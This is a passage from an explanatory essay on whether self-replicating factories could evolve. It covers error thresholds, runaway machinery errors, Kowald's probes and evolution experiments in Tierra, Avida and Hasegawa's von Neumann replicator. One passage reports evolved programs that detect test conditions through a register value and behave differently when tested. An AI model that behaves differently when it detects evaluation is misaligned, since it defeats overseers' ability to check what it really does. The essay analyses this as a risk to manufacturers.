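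The system also did not shed its useless payload in any of the 500 runs, unlike Spiegelman's RNA, which lost its genes. The genome's design made it hard for a mutation to skip a whole described string. Clark and colleagues also saw no collapse into simpler self-copiers, which had been common when other researchers tried blueprint-based replicators in the software worlds Tierra and Avida.

### Does rebuilding a machine erase its errors?

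In *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, Doubrovinski (2026) requires a self-reproducer to have both a code, or blueprint, and a machine, among other things. Doubrovinski identifies the two parts by changing them and examining the offspring. Changes to the code reappear in the offspring, but changes to the machine do not, because the offspring's machine is rebuilt from the code.

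Doubrovinski uses a simple model to show why the test has to involve a deliberate change. Let b be the blueprint and m the machine, and let dec(b) be the machine that b describes. A replicator could produce its offspring in either of these ways:

Rebuilding: (b, m) → (b, dec(b))

Copying: (b, m) → (b, m)

If the original machine matches its blueprint, so that m = dec(b), both rules produce the same family tree, and observing it for any number of generations would not reveal which rule was at work. But if someone alters m, the alteration disappears at once under the first rule and persists under the second.

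Under the rebuilding rule, dec is fixed, and the parent's machine has no influence on how it decodes the blueprint. Clark and colleagues' system does not have this separation. The parent's expressor does the decoding, so the next machine depends on both the blueprint and the parent:

next machine = F(m, b)

An expressor m breeds true with genome b if F(m, b) = m. With the original genome G0, both E0 and E2 breed true, but E1 does not, since F(E1, G0) = E2. The genome alone therefore does not determine which expressor the system will have, and a single building error can permanently switch a line from one true-breeding expressor to the other. Marletto's argument has the same gap if it is applied to a constructor that interprets its own recipe. The new body is built from the recipe, but what the recipe means depends on the old body.

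Doubrovinski's test is also less strict than the short definition suggests. A part counts as machine if, for at least half of all possible changes to it, the offspring carry almost no information about the change. A change that stops reproduction counts as not inherited. Most random changes to a complicated machine would probably stop it from reproducing, so a design could pass easily and still have a few alterations that persist, and these are the ones that matter for selection. To find them, a manufacturer would have to alter the machinery in many ways, concentrate on the versions that still worked, and follow each for at least two generations. In run 121, the misbuilt E1 differed from its offspring, and only the following generation showed that the new form would last.

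### From strings and cells to factories

In Stringmol, two strings can bind even if their binding sites match imperfectly, although the chance is lower, and Clark and colleagues suspect that this tolerance helps altered systems survive. If a factory controller stopped whenever a part number had no exact match, far fewer misreadings would presumably produce a working system. The simulated strings also share one container, so an expressor can read any genome it meets. A factory's constructor might only read its own blueprint, and a bad misreading would then end that factory's lineage without affecting the others.

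Experiments on living bacteria avoid the objection that the chemistry is artificial. In *E. coli*, a repressor protein switches off a group of genes for using lactose. One of these genes makes a pump, which brings in a chemical that disables the repressor. If the surroundings contain a moderate amount of the chemical, the genes stay on in cells that already have pumps and usually stay off in cells that don't. Both states can persist for more than 180 generations.

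In *Heritable Change Caused by Transient Transcription Errors* (2013), Gordon, Satory and colleagues modified the repressor gene so that cells made more mistakes when transcribing it into RNA, the temporary copy from which they make the protein. A mistake could leave a cell briefly short of repressor, allowing it to make some pumps. The cell then stayed on, and so did its descendants. After about 28 generations, around 2.5% of the cells had switched on, 6 to 12 times the proportion among control cells, whose repressor worked equally well but whose gene was less prone to such mistakes. Switching was 10,000 times as frequent as mutation in the gene, so changes in DNA could not explain it.

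The faulty RNA lasted only a short time, but the cells inherited a state that sustained itself. A factory might pass on something similar if it gave its offspring its current control settings along with the blueprint. A cell's history made a difference only when the concentration of the chemical was between 5 and 20 micromolar. Starting every new factory from the same standard settings should prevent this kind of inheritance, but it would not correct a short gauge.

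Heritable building errors could matter even if they are very rare among building errors, because building errors are so common. An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Transcriptional Infidelity Promotes Heritable Phenotypic Change in a Bistable Gene Network*, gives very rough rates of one error per billion units when cells copy DNA and one per 10,000 when they make protein. At those rates, if one building error in 100,000 were heritable, building would produce as many heritable errors per unit as copying does. The gap between the two error rates may well be wider in a factory, since computers can copy files almost perfectly while cutting tools wear. But nobody seems to have measured what share of a factory's building errors would recur in its offspring.

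## When do copying errors vanish, ruin a line or accumulate?

What happens to a blueprint error depends mainly on how often the copier makes mistakes and how much better factories with the original blueprint reproduce. For an error in the machinery, the main factor is how much of a machine's inaccuracy reappears in the machines it builds. Biologists and chemists worked out the formulas for predicting these outcomes in molecules and cells, so the formulas can only be a rough guide for factories.

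### Errors in the blueprint

Suppose a blueprint has L symbols and the copier gets each one wrong with probability u. The chance that a whole copy is perfect is

Q = (1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

If u, the chance of miscopying each symbol, is one in a million, about 90% of the copies of a 100,000-symbol blueprint are perfect. But after ten generations of copying copies, only about 37% of lines still have the original text. Without selection, the original would eventually disappear.

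Eigen (1971), in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, worked out when selection can preserve it. Let s be the number of copies that a factory with the original blueprint makes for every one that a factory with a faulty blueprint makes. If originals are a share x of all factories, their share in the next generation is

x′ = sQx / (sx + 1 − x)

The top line counts the perfect copies that the originals make, and the bottom line counts everybody's copies. When originals are rare, the bottom line is close to 1, so each generation multiplies their share by sQ. They recover from low numbers if sQ is greater than 1, and dwindle if it is less. The blueprint can therefore persist only if

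L < ln s / u

This limit, called the error threshold, is about 693,000 symbols when u = 10^-6 and s = 2. Below the limit, the originals' share settles at (sQ − 1)/(s − 1), which falls quickly as the blueprint gets longer.

| Symbols in the blueprint | Perfect copies | Lasting share of originals |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 90% | 81% |
| 500,000 | 61% | 21% |
| 600,000 | 55% | 10% |
| 690,000 | 50.2% | 0.3% |
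| 700,000 | 49.7% | none |

Accuracy affects the limit much more than the advantage s does, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of s. Raising s from 2 to 10 would extend the limit to 2.3 million symbols, while coding methods that made u ten times smaller would extend it to 6.9 million.

The derivation assumes that all faulty blueprints are equally bad and that a second error never repairs the first. Ignoring repairs changes the threshold very little. Schuster, in *Evolution on “realistic” fitness landscapes*, considers a sequence of 50 symbols that replicates ten times as fast as its mutants. The formula without repairs gives a threshold of 4.501% errors per symbol, while in the full calculation the original's share falls to one in a thousand at 4.509%. Treating all faulty blueprints as equally bad is less realistic. When mutants replicate at different rates, Schuster still finds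 thresholds, but also error rates at which one dominant sequence abruptly gives way to another.

In a factory, L should count only the symbols where an error makes a difference, which excludes, for example, the comments in Hintze's self-copying program. If nearly all errors in the symbols that count stop the factory from reproducing, there are no faulty competitors and the comparison with s no longer applies. The line then survives if each factory makes, on average, more than one perfect copy before it wears out. For a factory that builds two others in its lifetime, Q must be above one half, which happens to give the same limit of 693,000 symbols.

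### Why a high error rate is not a defence

Very poor copying would not prevent selection as well as perfect copying, because a variant could still last long enough to spread. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann show in *Quasispecies Made Simple* that crossing the error threshold means that one type displaces another, not necessarily that the population dies out.

In one of their examples, the first type has three offspring and the second has two, but mutation spoils twice as large a share of the first type's offspring. If the shares are 20% and 10%, the first type leaves 2.4 good copies of itself and the second leaves 1.8. At 50% and 25%, both leave 1.5. Beyond that point the second type wins despite having fewer offspring, because mutation spoils a smaller share of them. The second type goes extinct only when mutation spoils more than half of its offspring. Selection thus continues above the first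 type's threshold and favours designs that tolerate errors. In an industry, such a design might be a factory with a shorter blueprint and fewer functions.

Perfect copying, by contrast, would supply no new variants. Between zero error and the threshold, selection has new variants to act on and blueprints stable enough to keep an improvement. *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?* (Altenberg, 2019) quotes a 1977 paper in which Eigen and Peter Schuster describe the threshold as the mutation rate "at which evolution is fastest, but which must not be surpassed". They were writing about molecules under selection, and a factory population near its threshold would consist mostly of defective factories.

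Digital copying would probably keep an industry far below the threshold. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, a paper on replicators for the Moon, Ellery and Eiben write that spacecraft systems routinely achieve one wrong bit in a billion, and that one in 10^15 would be desirable. At the first rate, with s = 2, the limit on blueprint length is about 693 million bits. At the second, a blueprint of a billion bits would contain an error in about one copy in a million. Blueprint errors would then be unlikely to ruin the industry, but a useful one could still occasionally appear, and accurate copying would preserve it.

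### Errors that machines pass on

In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel described a danger that cells face even if their DNA is perfect. A cell builds proteins with machinery that itself consists partly of proteins. If the machinery makes mistakes when it builds its own replacement, the replacement may make more mistakes, and so on. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked*, give Orgel's rule for this feedback. With slightly different letters, it is

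e(n+1) = a + b e(n)

For a line of factories, e(n) could be the error in the machinery of generation n, a the new error that arises in each generation, and b the proportion of a parent's error that reappears in its offspring. Nobody has shown that factories would follow such a simple rule, but it illustrates the possible effects of feedback.

If b is less than 1, the error rises until it levels off at a/(1 − b), where the new error in each generation equals the part of the old error that isn't passed on. If b is 1 or more, the error keeps rising and the line deteriorates until its factories can no longer reproduce. This is an error catastrophe in Orgel's sense, though geneticists also use the term for crossing Eigen's threshold. The table shows a line that starts with perfect machinery and adds one micrometre of error in each generation.

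| b | Error after 10 generations | After 50 generations | Final level |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | none |

The same number, b, determines how long a particular physical fault lasts, and so measures how heritable the fault is. If two factories differ by d, their offspring differ by bd, because both add the same a, and their descendants after n generations differ by b^n d. With b = 0.5, less than a thousandth of the difference remains after ten generations, while with b = 0.9 about a third does.

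For the short gauge in the earlier example, b is 1, because each factory copies its parent's gauge and nothing corrects the length back towards 100 mm. But a gauge can also come out too long, so some of the errors cancel. If each copying step adds an error of about 0.01 mm in either direction, the typical deviation after 100 generations is 0.1 mm, not 1 mm. Different lines would drift to different heritable lengths. Checking every new gauge against an independent standard would lower b.

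A serious limitation of the rule is that it allows only one stable level of error when b is below 1. The constructors simulated by Clark and colleagues had at least two stable forms, since the original expressor and the altered one both bred true. Machinery of this kind might correct small deviations but pass on a large one indefinitely. A manufacturer who measured b from small faults could miss this possibility.

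### Do cells suffer from runaway errors?

In mathematical models from the 1970s, cells have the same two possible outcomes, depending on how accurately they build proteins. Living cells normally seem accurate enough to avoid the catastrophe. According to *Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity*, experiments in the 1980s on human cells and on rat and mouse livers found no clear rise in errors with age. These tests may have been too insensitive to detect rare errors.

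Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and lifespan across all their yeast strains, but one appeared when they analysed only the longer-lived strains. When they replaced one gene with another strain's version, errors fell by about 8% and lifespan rose by about 9%. This is good evidence that errors, or something closely related to them, affect how long yeast lives, but it is not evidence of runaway feedback. The researchers assumed b = 1.5 in their simulations and acknowledge that the true value may not exceed 1.

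Errors in machinery can also cause errors in the blueprint. *Phenotypic and Genetic Consequences of Protein Damage* points out that badly made proteins could raise the mutation rate, because proteins copy and repair DNA. Similarly, a factory whose copier slowly deteriorated might have a low u at first and a much higher one later.

Orgel also thought that a cell would need selection against inaccurate machinery to escape the feedback, and that this could work only if the products of each piece of machinery stayed at least partly separate. Otherwise accurate and inaccurate machinery would share the consequences. Ichihashi and Yomo's droplets separated RNA strands in much this way. Factories that build their own successors would already be separate, so selection among them could slow or stop a decline.

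### Kowald's declining probes

In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) applies Orgel's idea to spacecraft that land on asteroids or moons, copy themselves and send the copies to other stars. Such craft could in principle cross the galaxy in a few million years, yet nobody has found one in our solar system. Kowald suggests that the probes deteriorate over successive generations until they no longer work. Cutting, welding and measuring are never exact, and the resulting decline can happen "without a single bit being changed" in the probes' computers.

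In the model, a probe's working condition S after n generations is

S(n) = q^n

and the time it needs to copy itself is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where S_d is the condition at which copying stops. Kowald sets q at 0.95, a loss of 5% per generation, S_d at 0.1, and k at 425, so that the first generation takes 500 years. By the twentieth generation, copying takes about 1,640 years, and by the fortieth nearly 15,000. After 45 generations it stops.

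Kowald assumes that the stars are five light years apart and that the probes travel at 1% of the speed of light. The probes explore the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take another 114,000, and they never get beyond 225 light years. Without the decline, they would reach that distance in 45,000 years.

In this model, any value of q below 1 eventually produces the breakdown, and the error never levels off. If error is measured as −ln S, each generation adds 0.051 to the error it inherited and passes on the total, so Orgel's b is exactly 1. Kowald calls this a toy model and accepts that engineers could in principle build a probe that did not decline.

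Kowald argues that a probe's designers would not want strict quality control, because it requires extra equipment and rejects more parts, so a slightly less accurate probe can copy itself sooner. The designers also have limited lifespans and budgets, and would care little about stars that their probes reach only after tens of thousands of years. He concludes that the best design always ends in an error catastrophe.

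The trade-off is plausible, but the conclusion is too strong. Kowald sketches how copying time might depend on accuracy but does not calculate how accurate the fastest design would be. If badly fitting parts cause enough delays, that design could be accurate enough to avoid decline. Still, some deterioration might well be acceptable in an industry that needed only a few generations. Ellery and Eiben's lunar plan reaches about two million units in 13 generations. If those units lost 5% per generation and followed Kowald's formula, the thirteenth generation would take about twice as long to copy itself as the first, but would still work.

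A more important problem is that Kowald's probes are all identical within a generation. Real copies would differ, and the better ones would copy themselves sooner. Suppose each probe builds two copies, one of which loses 10% of its function while the other loses nothing. The average loss is still 5%, but one line of probes is never damaged, and it keeps copying at full speed after the worst lines have stopped.

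This rescue depends on some copies being as good as their parents. If even the best copy always lost 1%, the best line would reach the breakdown level after about 230 generations. Small populations also face what biologists call Muller's ratchet. The few undamaged members may all disappear by chance, and if errors rarely reverse, nothing restores them. The next-best group may later disappear in the same way, so mildly harmful errors accumulate even though selection opposes each one. The ratchet also applies to blueprints. In the first table, a population of 1,000 factories with 690,000-symbol blueprints would have only about three originals, which chance could easily eliminate.

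Designers therefore cannot rely on deterioration to keep factories from evolving. Where factories vary, the lines that survive deterioration will tend to be those that copy themselves best under the new conditions.

### How long would a takeover take?

The calculation for the factory that skipped its test run also works for smaller and larger advantages. If ordinary factories double in number every 12 months and a variant doubles every 11, the ratio of variants to ordinary factories doubles every 132 months, or 11 years, since 1/11 − 1/12 = 1/132. If that ratio starts at one in a million, it must double about 20 times before the two kinds are equal in number, since 2^20 is about a million. This takes about 220 years. If the variant doubles every 6 months instead, the ratio doubles every year and the numbers are equal in about 20 years. Eigen's equations for competing molecules have the same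 exponential form.

| Variant's doubling time | Years to draw level from one in a thousand | From one in a million |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 11.9 months | 1,190 | 2,370 |
| 11 months | 110 | 220 |
| 9 months | 30 | 60 |
| 6 months | 10 | 20 |

A variant that starts out a thousand times rarer takes only twice as long to spread. Small advantages spread very slowly, so an operator who inspected the factories every few years would have many chances to notice the change, but the variant would be rare for most of that time. The six-month variant takes two decades to reach half the population, and at the end of the first it is still only about one in a thousand.

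Growth can't continue for that long. A million factories doubling every year would become about a trillion in 20 years, and after 220 years their number would have more than 70 digits. What happens next depends on how growth ends. If all copying stops, the shares stay as they are. If factories continue to replace old ones, selection continues, but more slowly if replacements are infrequent. An operator could decide which factory fills each vacancy, and then copying quickly might bring no advantage.

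A small advantage in reproduction speed has a limited effect if the population grows for only a short time. In Ellery and Eiben's plan, each unit makes two offspring per generation, so the population triples. Suppose a generation normally takes 12 months. Over 13 such generations, a variant that is present from the start and takes 11 months would increase less than fourfold relative to the others. One that takes 6 months could increase more than a millionfold. An error can also become common without any advantage if it occurs early enough. If a population grows from one factory by doubling, an error in the first copy's blueprint ends up in half of all factories.

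Chance matters most when a variant is new. Suppose the number of factories is fixed, copies finish at random times, and each new factory replaces an old one picked at random. If the variant copies itself r times as fast as the others, then whenever its numbers change, they are r times as likely to rise as to fall. In a large population, a faster line that starts with one factory dies out with probability 1/r. For the 11-month variant, r is 12/11, so it disappears 11 times out of 12. The 6-month variant disappears half the time. A variant with no advantage can also take over, but in a population of N factories the chance is 1/N. Lines don't die out this way during growth, when nobody scraps any factories.

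Larger populations also produce more errors. If 1,000 factories each build one replacement a year, with 100,000-symbol blueprints and u = 10^-6, they make about 100 blueprint errors a year. If one error in 100,000 shortened copying from 12 months to 11 (an invented figure), such a variant would appear about once in 1,000 years, and one that survived its early risks about once in 12,000 years. With a million factories, a surviving variant would appear about once in 12 years, or once in 12 billion years if u were 10^-15.

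Physical faults would probably arise much more often, but most would fade before they could spread. Suppose that a fault makes one factory in a thousand copy itself in 11 months, and that each generation keeps a fraction b of the previous generation's gain in speed. For its descendants ever to equal the other factories in number, b would have to be above about 0.99, or about 0.93 if the fault halved the copying time. The copied gauge, with b equal to 1, would meet either requirement.

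## What happened when self-copying programs were left to evolve?

The takeover formulas give the speed at which a faster variant spreads, but not the kinds of variant that are likely to appear. Programs that copy themselves in a computer's memory provide some evidence on this, because researchers can run them for thousands of generations and inspect every one.

### Tierra

In the early 1990s, the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds about 60,000 instructions. He put in one program of 80 instructions that only copied itself into free memory. Each copy had its own simulated processor. The processors took turns to run and occasionally made mistakes, so some copies differed from their parents. Programs that made more copies with their share of processor time and memory became more common, without Ray choosing which should do well.

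Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that this one ancestor gave rise to tens of thousands of kinds of self-copying program, in hundreds of sizes. Shorter programs had an advantage because they had less to copy, much like Spiegelman's RNA. Within a few hours, evolution improved the programs' efficiency by a factor of 5.75. Some programs had "unrolled the loop", a trick that human programmers also use. The ancestor checked whether it had finished after copying each instruction, while an unrolled program copies several instructions before each check.

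Parasites also evolved. These were programs that had lost their own copying code and used a neighbour's to copy themselves. They could do this because a jump instruction in Tierra specifies its destination by a short pattern, and the processor searches outwards in both directions for the nearest match, which may be in another program. Parasites were shorter than their neighbours, so they copied themselves sooner. Programs that resisted the parasites evolved next, followed by parasites that got around the resistance. Then came "hyper-parasites", which made the parasites copy the hyper-parasites instead of themselves and drove the parasites to extinction. The survivors evolved into programs that could reproduce only in groups, and cheats then invaded the groups.

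The parasites resemble the molecular free riders in Ichihashi and Yomo's open mixtures, which also depended on machinery that others provided. A factory could become a parasite in the same way if its instructions were to use the nearest suitable machine tool, without specifying that the tool be its own.

Ray gave three reasons for using a simulated computer. Evolving programs on a real one might turn into viruses that were hard to remove, and they would become obsolete when that model of computer did. Ordinary machine code is also "brittle", meaning that nearly any random change stops a program from working. Ray therefore gave Tierra only 32 instructions, with no numbers attached to them, whereas a typical real processor has billions of possible instructions if one counts the attached numbers. Computer viruses copy themselves but, in Ray's view, are unlikely to evolve. (The authors of *Does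 self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) tested this general question on 170 self-copying programs.)

### Avida and rewards for useful work

Avida, a later system, gives each program its own processor and memory at one point on a grid. A program reproduces by overwriting a neighbour. The standard ancestor has only 15 instructions, partly because one of Avida's built-in instructions does the copying.

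Experimenters can also reward programs for solving problems by giving them extra processor time, which lets them copy themselves sooner. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues used such rewards to study how a complicated function evolves. The hardest function they rewarded compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they match. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded simpler logical functions, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only the hardest one. The hardest function could evolve from parts of the simpler ones.

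A manufacturer might unintentionally create similar rewards, for example by sending more metal to factories with higher output. That would favour whatever raised the measured output, including errors that did not improve the goods.

### Evoloops

Tierra and Avida need their processors to make mistakes in order to evolve, but evoloops, which Hiroki Sayama introduced in 1999, evolve without any random errors. They are based on a small loop on a grid of cells that Christopher Langton designed in 1984. Instructions circulate around Langton's loop and make it build a second loop with the same instructions. The copies are exact, so Langton's loops do not evolve.

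Sayama changed the rules so that a loop could survive some kinds of damage, while a broken one dissolved and freed its space. Each cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its four neighbours, so the same starting pattern always produces the same history. Variation comes from collisions between loops during reproduction, which can alter a loop's instructions, and some altered loops still work. Small loops need less time and space to reproduce, and they take over. Sayama and Nehaniv report that the loops' instructions kept changing long after their size had reached the minimum.

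Accurate copying is therefore not enough to prevent variation if replicators can interfere with one another. Two factories building on neighbouring sites might interfere if their robots used the same radio channel and one factory's commands reached the other's robots.

### Programs with a blueprint

The programs in Tierra and Avida normally reproduce by copying their whole bodies, and have no separate blueprint. Taylor argues that this is still genetic reproduction, although he finds the distinction blurred. A factory would be more like von Neumann's machine, which has a separate constructor and copier. Barry McMullin and two doctoral students at Dublin City University wrote programs with this design. Tomonori Hasegawa designed one for Avida, and Declan Baugh designed one for Tierra.

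*On the Evolution of Genotype-Phenotype Mapping* (Hasegawa, 2015) describes a program with a body of 322 instructions and a blueprint of 322 code numbers. The body includes a look-up table with 28 entries, one for each instruction in the language. To reproduce, the program reads each code number from the blueprint, finds the matching instruction in the table and writes it into the offspring's body. When the body is complete, the program copies the blueprint number by number, without using the table. The program reproduced correctly when there were no errors.

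Hasegawa then ran it 30 times with an error rate that altered about 11% of offspring. Each run lasted about as long as 29 generations of the original program. In 6 runs, a program with a changed blueprint became the most common kind. Hasegawa traced one of these programs step by step and found that a single error had turned it into a self-copier.

The error replaced an instruction that stored a number with one that subtracted 1 from it. As a result, the building routine no longer had the right numbers and stopped after writing two instructions, the second of which was incorrect. The copying routine then began with the second instruction of the body instead of the first number of the blueprint. It overwrote the incorrect instruction and continued to the end of the blueprint, producing a complete and working offspring.

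| | Original | Mutant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instructions written by the building routine | 322 | 2 |
| Instructions and code numbers copied | 322 | 643 |
| Steps needed to reproduce | 52,218 | 22,172 |

The mutant reproduced faster than the original because it no longer used the blueprint to build anything, and building was slow. The original took 128 steps to look up and write each instruction, but only 34 to copy each code number. The mutant copied twice as much but skipped nearly all the building, so it reproduced in 42% of the time the original took. It still carried the blueprint and passed it on. When Hasegawa put the two programs into the same world and switched off errors, the mutant displaced the original.

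The mutants in the other five runs reproduced in almost the same number of steps. Hasegawa thinks they were probably self-copiers too, but did not trace them in full. In four more runs, a program with an altered body and an unaltered blueprint became the most common. Hasegawa suspects that some or all of them were also self-copiers. If so, they are an extreme case of the constructor route. An error in building a body is not normally heritable, but it becomes heritable if it makes the body copy itself.

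McMullin and Hasegawa, in *Von Neumann Redux*, were surprised that one error was enough to produce a self-copier. They were not surprised that self-copiers won once they had appeared, since these skip the work of reading a blueprint without penalty. They consider the change essentially irreversible. Von Neumann had expected most errors of this kind to make the offspring sterile, and most did. Hasegawa examined all 8,694 possible single changes to the blueprint and found that about a tenth could start a line that kept growing.

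### Collapse in Tierra, and the rules that prevented it

Baugh's program for Tierra also maintained a stable population without errors. According to Clark and colleagues, it collapsed into self-copiers at any error rate above zero in the early experiments.

Baugh (2015) describes a second kind of failure, which he calls "pathological constructors", in *Implementing von Neumann’s architecture for machine self reproduction*. Tierra sometimes deletes a whole section of a program during copying. If it deletes part of an offspring's blueprint, the offspring still has a working body, because its parent built the body from an intact blueprint. The offspring reproduces very quickly because it has so little to read and copy, but its own offspring don't work. Several such programs at once can fill the memory with nonworking offspring and wipe out the population.

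A defect can cause this failure without lasting for many generations. A factory with half its blueprint missing could likewise waste metal and building sites on factories that would never run. The one-generation delay makes the problem harder to notice, because the factory with the damaged blueprint looks normal. Checking that a new factory's blueprint is complete before letting it build anything should prevent this.

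In later experiments, Baugh allowed a program to produce only offspring of its own length. Clark and colleagues report that this rule effectively banned both the self-copiers and the pathological constructors. It would not have stopped the self-copier that Hasegawa traced in Avida, because that program was the same length as its parent. A more general rule would have to depend on how the offspring was made, or make self-copying slower than building from a blueprint. McMullin and Hasegawa planned to favour blueprints in some such way.

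Once self-copiers were no longer a problem, the Dublin researchers could study changes in how a program reads its blueprint. *Evolution of genotype-phenotype mapping in a von Neumann self-reproduction* (Baugh and McMullin, 2013) describes runs of about 250,000 generations. The program needed 28 of the 64 entries in its look-up table to reproduce, and the other 36 did nothing. Parasites appeared, as they had in Ray's experiments, and duplicates of the useful entries gradually replaced all 36 unused ones.

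The useless entries disappeared because they were much easier to lose than to regain. A program builds its offspring's table by looking up each entry in its own table. An error in the blueprint can replace one entry with another that the table already contains, but it cannot restore an entry that the table has lost. Losing any of the 28 useful entries was fatal, but a program could lose any of the other 36 without effect.

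The same thing could happen with the rack of sample parts described earlier. Suppose a second steel pin replaces the rack's only brass pin, which no machine in the factory uses. If a later blueprint called for a brass pin, the constructor would make a steel one. Restoring the original blueprint would not help here either. In Baugh's experiments, lost entries returned only when an error in the offspring's body happened to put one back.

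Baugh and McMullin attribute these losses mainly to the mechanics of copying, not to selection. They suggest selection could later favour tables in which a blueprint error is less likely to matter, but they had not tested this.

### Copying that arises by itself

Experiments in Tierra and Avida begin with a program that can already reproduce. In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues showed that this is not always necessary. They filled a simulated memory with random programs, and self-copying programs emerged as these interacted, even though the researchers had set no goal. This happened both in a minimal language and in the machine code of the Z80, a 1970s processor.

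*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, July 2026) combined this with problem-solving. The experiment began with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, divided into 32 groups. Each group had its own polynomial to calculate, such as 2n or n² + n. In each round, every program had a 1 in 64 chance of having one of its bytes replaced at random. The computer then paired programs and tested the first of each pair on three inputs. If that program gave the right answers, the pair interacted with a probability of between 0.7 and 1, depending on how many steps the program had used. If it failed, the probability was 0.3.

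During an interaction, the computer joined the two programs end to end, ran the result for up to 512 instructions, and split it into two again. The rules didn't copy programs, so a program could spread only if its own instructions happened to write its bytes over its partner's. Most partners were neighbours in the same group, but 5% came from anywhere in the population.

Self-copying and problem-solving both emerged consistently within a million rounds. The first successful copiers moved their bytes two at a time, which took all 32 bytes of the program. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could solve problems, so fewer problems were solved. Later, they were replaced by a kind that needed only four bytes to reproduce, because it used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. The remaining 28 bytes were free for calculations, and errors there did not stop the program from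 copying itself.

This takeover also happened, more slowly, when the researchers removed the tests. Disabling the block-copying instruction, which was the easiest improvement, delayed selection, but the programs still evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. They did so consistently only when solving problems brought a reward. Without the reward, the change was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

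In a minority of runs, programs also evolved to behave differently during the test. One of the processor's registers, a small store for a number, held the test input during tests, which was usually above zero, and always held zero in ordinary interactions. Programs used this difference to stop early during tests, which saved steps, while still copying themselves in interactions. This was not cheating, because they still gave the right answers. But it shows that simple selection can produce a program that distinguishes a test from normal operation without understanding what a test is.

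The harder problems required contact between groups. Isolated groups solved only the simplest kind of polynomial, while groups that had 5% of their pairings across the whole population progressed to quadratic and cubic ones. Too much contact also hurt performance. A single population of 524,288 programs working on one problem did much worse than the 32 connected groups, even when the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. As in Lenski's experiment, solutions to easier problems seem to have helped programs solve harder ones.

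In a further comparison, the researchers copied the programs perfectly, so the programs no longer had to reproduce on their own. Random changes continued, and the programs solved more of the hard problems than before. An industry that copied blueprints very reliably could have a similar result if errors entered in some other way, such as while the files were in storage, because the copier would preserve the useful errors.

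### Has any system gone on evolving?

Researchers call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new kinds of adaptation and does not settle into a fixed state. Many also require growing complexity. There is no agreed test. In one approach, the philosopher Mark Bedau and colleagues record how long each new component, such as a gene or a kind of program, stays in use, and compare the result with a "shadow" population in which survival is random. If new components keep appearing that last longer than they would by chance, that is evidence that evolution is still producing useful novelties.

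Ray described Tierra as open-ended because it kept producing interactions that he had not designed. But *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*, a thesis about a related system called Cosmos, found models of this type deficient in both theory and method. Sayama and Nehaniv write that in nearly all the evolving systems built on grids and similar spaces, one or a few successful species eventually dominate. Changing the environment can delay this, though perhaps not indefinitely.

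In 2017, two research groups reported open-ended evolution in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow fixed or changing rules. One group used Bedau's measures, and the other found that unbounded novelty was easiest to obtain when the rules changed in response to the state of the system. But in a 2024 review, Sayama and Nehaniv point out that these studies examined complicated patterns in general, not populations of self-replicators. More recent systems such as Lenia, where smooth patterns move like microscopic animals, can produce self-copying forms. Researchers have begun to add mutation to these systems, but full evolution by natural selection was still a goal at the time of the review.

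Cicala and colleagues observed both reproduction and problem-solving evolve from random code, but they acknowledge that 32 bytes limited what their programs could do. With 64 groups, the programs evolved to calculate polynomials up to the sixth degree. The researchers chose the problems, which were all of one type.

### Harm needs fewer steps than open-ended evolution

The lack of open-ended evolution in software is only weak reassurance for a manufacturer, because a factory lineage could cause trouble without continually inventing new things. It might only have to lose its test run or its production line for customers' goods. Hasegawa's program stopped using its blueprint after one error. In the run he traced, that error occurred within the time of about eight generations, when no more than a few hundred programs could have existed, and the new self-copier was the most common kind after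 about 13. Researchers studying open-ended evolution count it as a failure when one fast-copying type takes over and the system stalls, but a manufacturer may be worried about that very outcome.

Copying is far easier in a computer than in a factory. In Avida, a program's body and blueprint are made of the same symbols, so a routine that copies one can also copy the other. A factory's copier duplicates files, and no small error would enable it to duplicate a lathe. McMullin and Hasegawa acknowledge that Avida makes self-copying extremely easy, and that complex organisms in the real world could not reproduce that way. Of the results, the collapse into self-copiers therefore probably applies least to factories.

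Programs also go through many more random changes than factories would. In a million rounds, Cicala and colleagues' computer made about 8 billion. The thousand factories in the earlier example, which make 100 blueprint errors a year between them, would need about 80 million years to make as many. An industry is very unlikely to arrive at anything that takes that many random changes to find.

The objection is weaker for changes that remove something. A factory can already reproduce, and its blueprint would probably be a digital file, so deleting a step would not require a new way of copying machinery. The parasites in Tierra also began by losing code they could do without. The risk depends on how many of a factory's possible errors would leave it working and let it reproduce sooner.

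## Could a designed machine yield working variants, and what would selection favour?

Programs can evolve in Tierra and Avida, but a factory's engineers would have no reason to make it evolvable. Drexler, Freitas and Merkle think this difference is very important, arguing that organisms tolerate small random changes because they evolved through them, whereas such changes usually break a designed machine.

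### The brittleness argument

Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* includes Drexler's own summary of his argument. A lineage evolves through small, uncoordinated changes, and it must still work and compete after each one. This requirement affects how organisms are organised and how they develop. Engineers don't face it, so they can redesign a shaft, its bearing and its housing together, even though a machine with only one of these changes would jam, because nobody has to build that machine.

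Copying errors occur independently, so a change that needs several of them at once is very unlikely. Suppose that fitting a wider pipe requires changes to ten separate blueprint entries, and that each change has a one in a million chance of occurring in any copy. All ten would occur together in one copy out of 10^60. Selection could not build up the set gradually either, because a factory with only some of the changes would leak.

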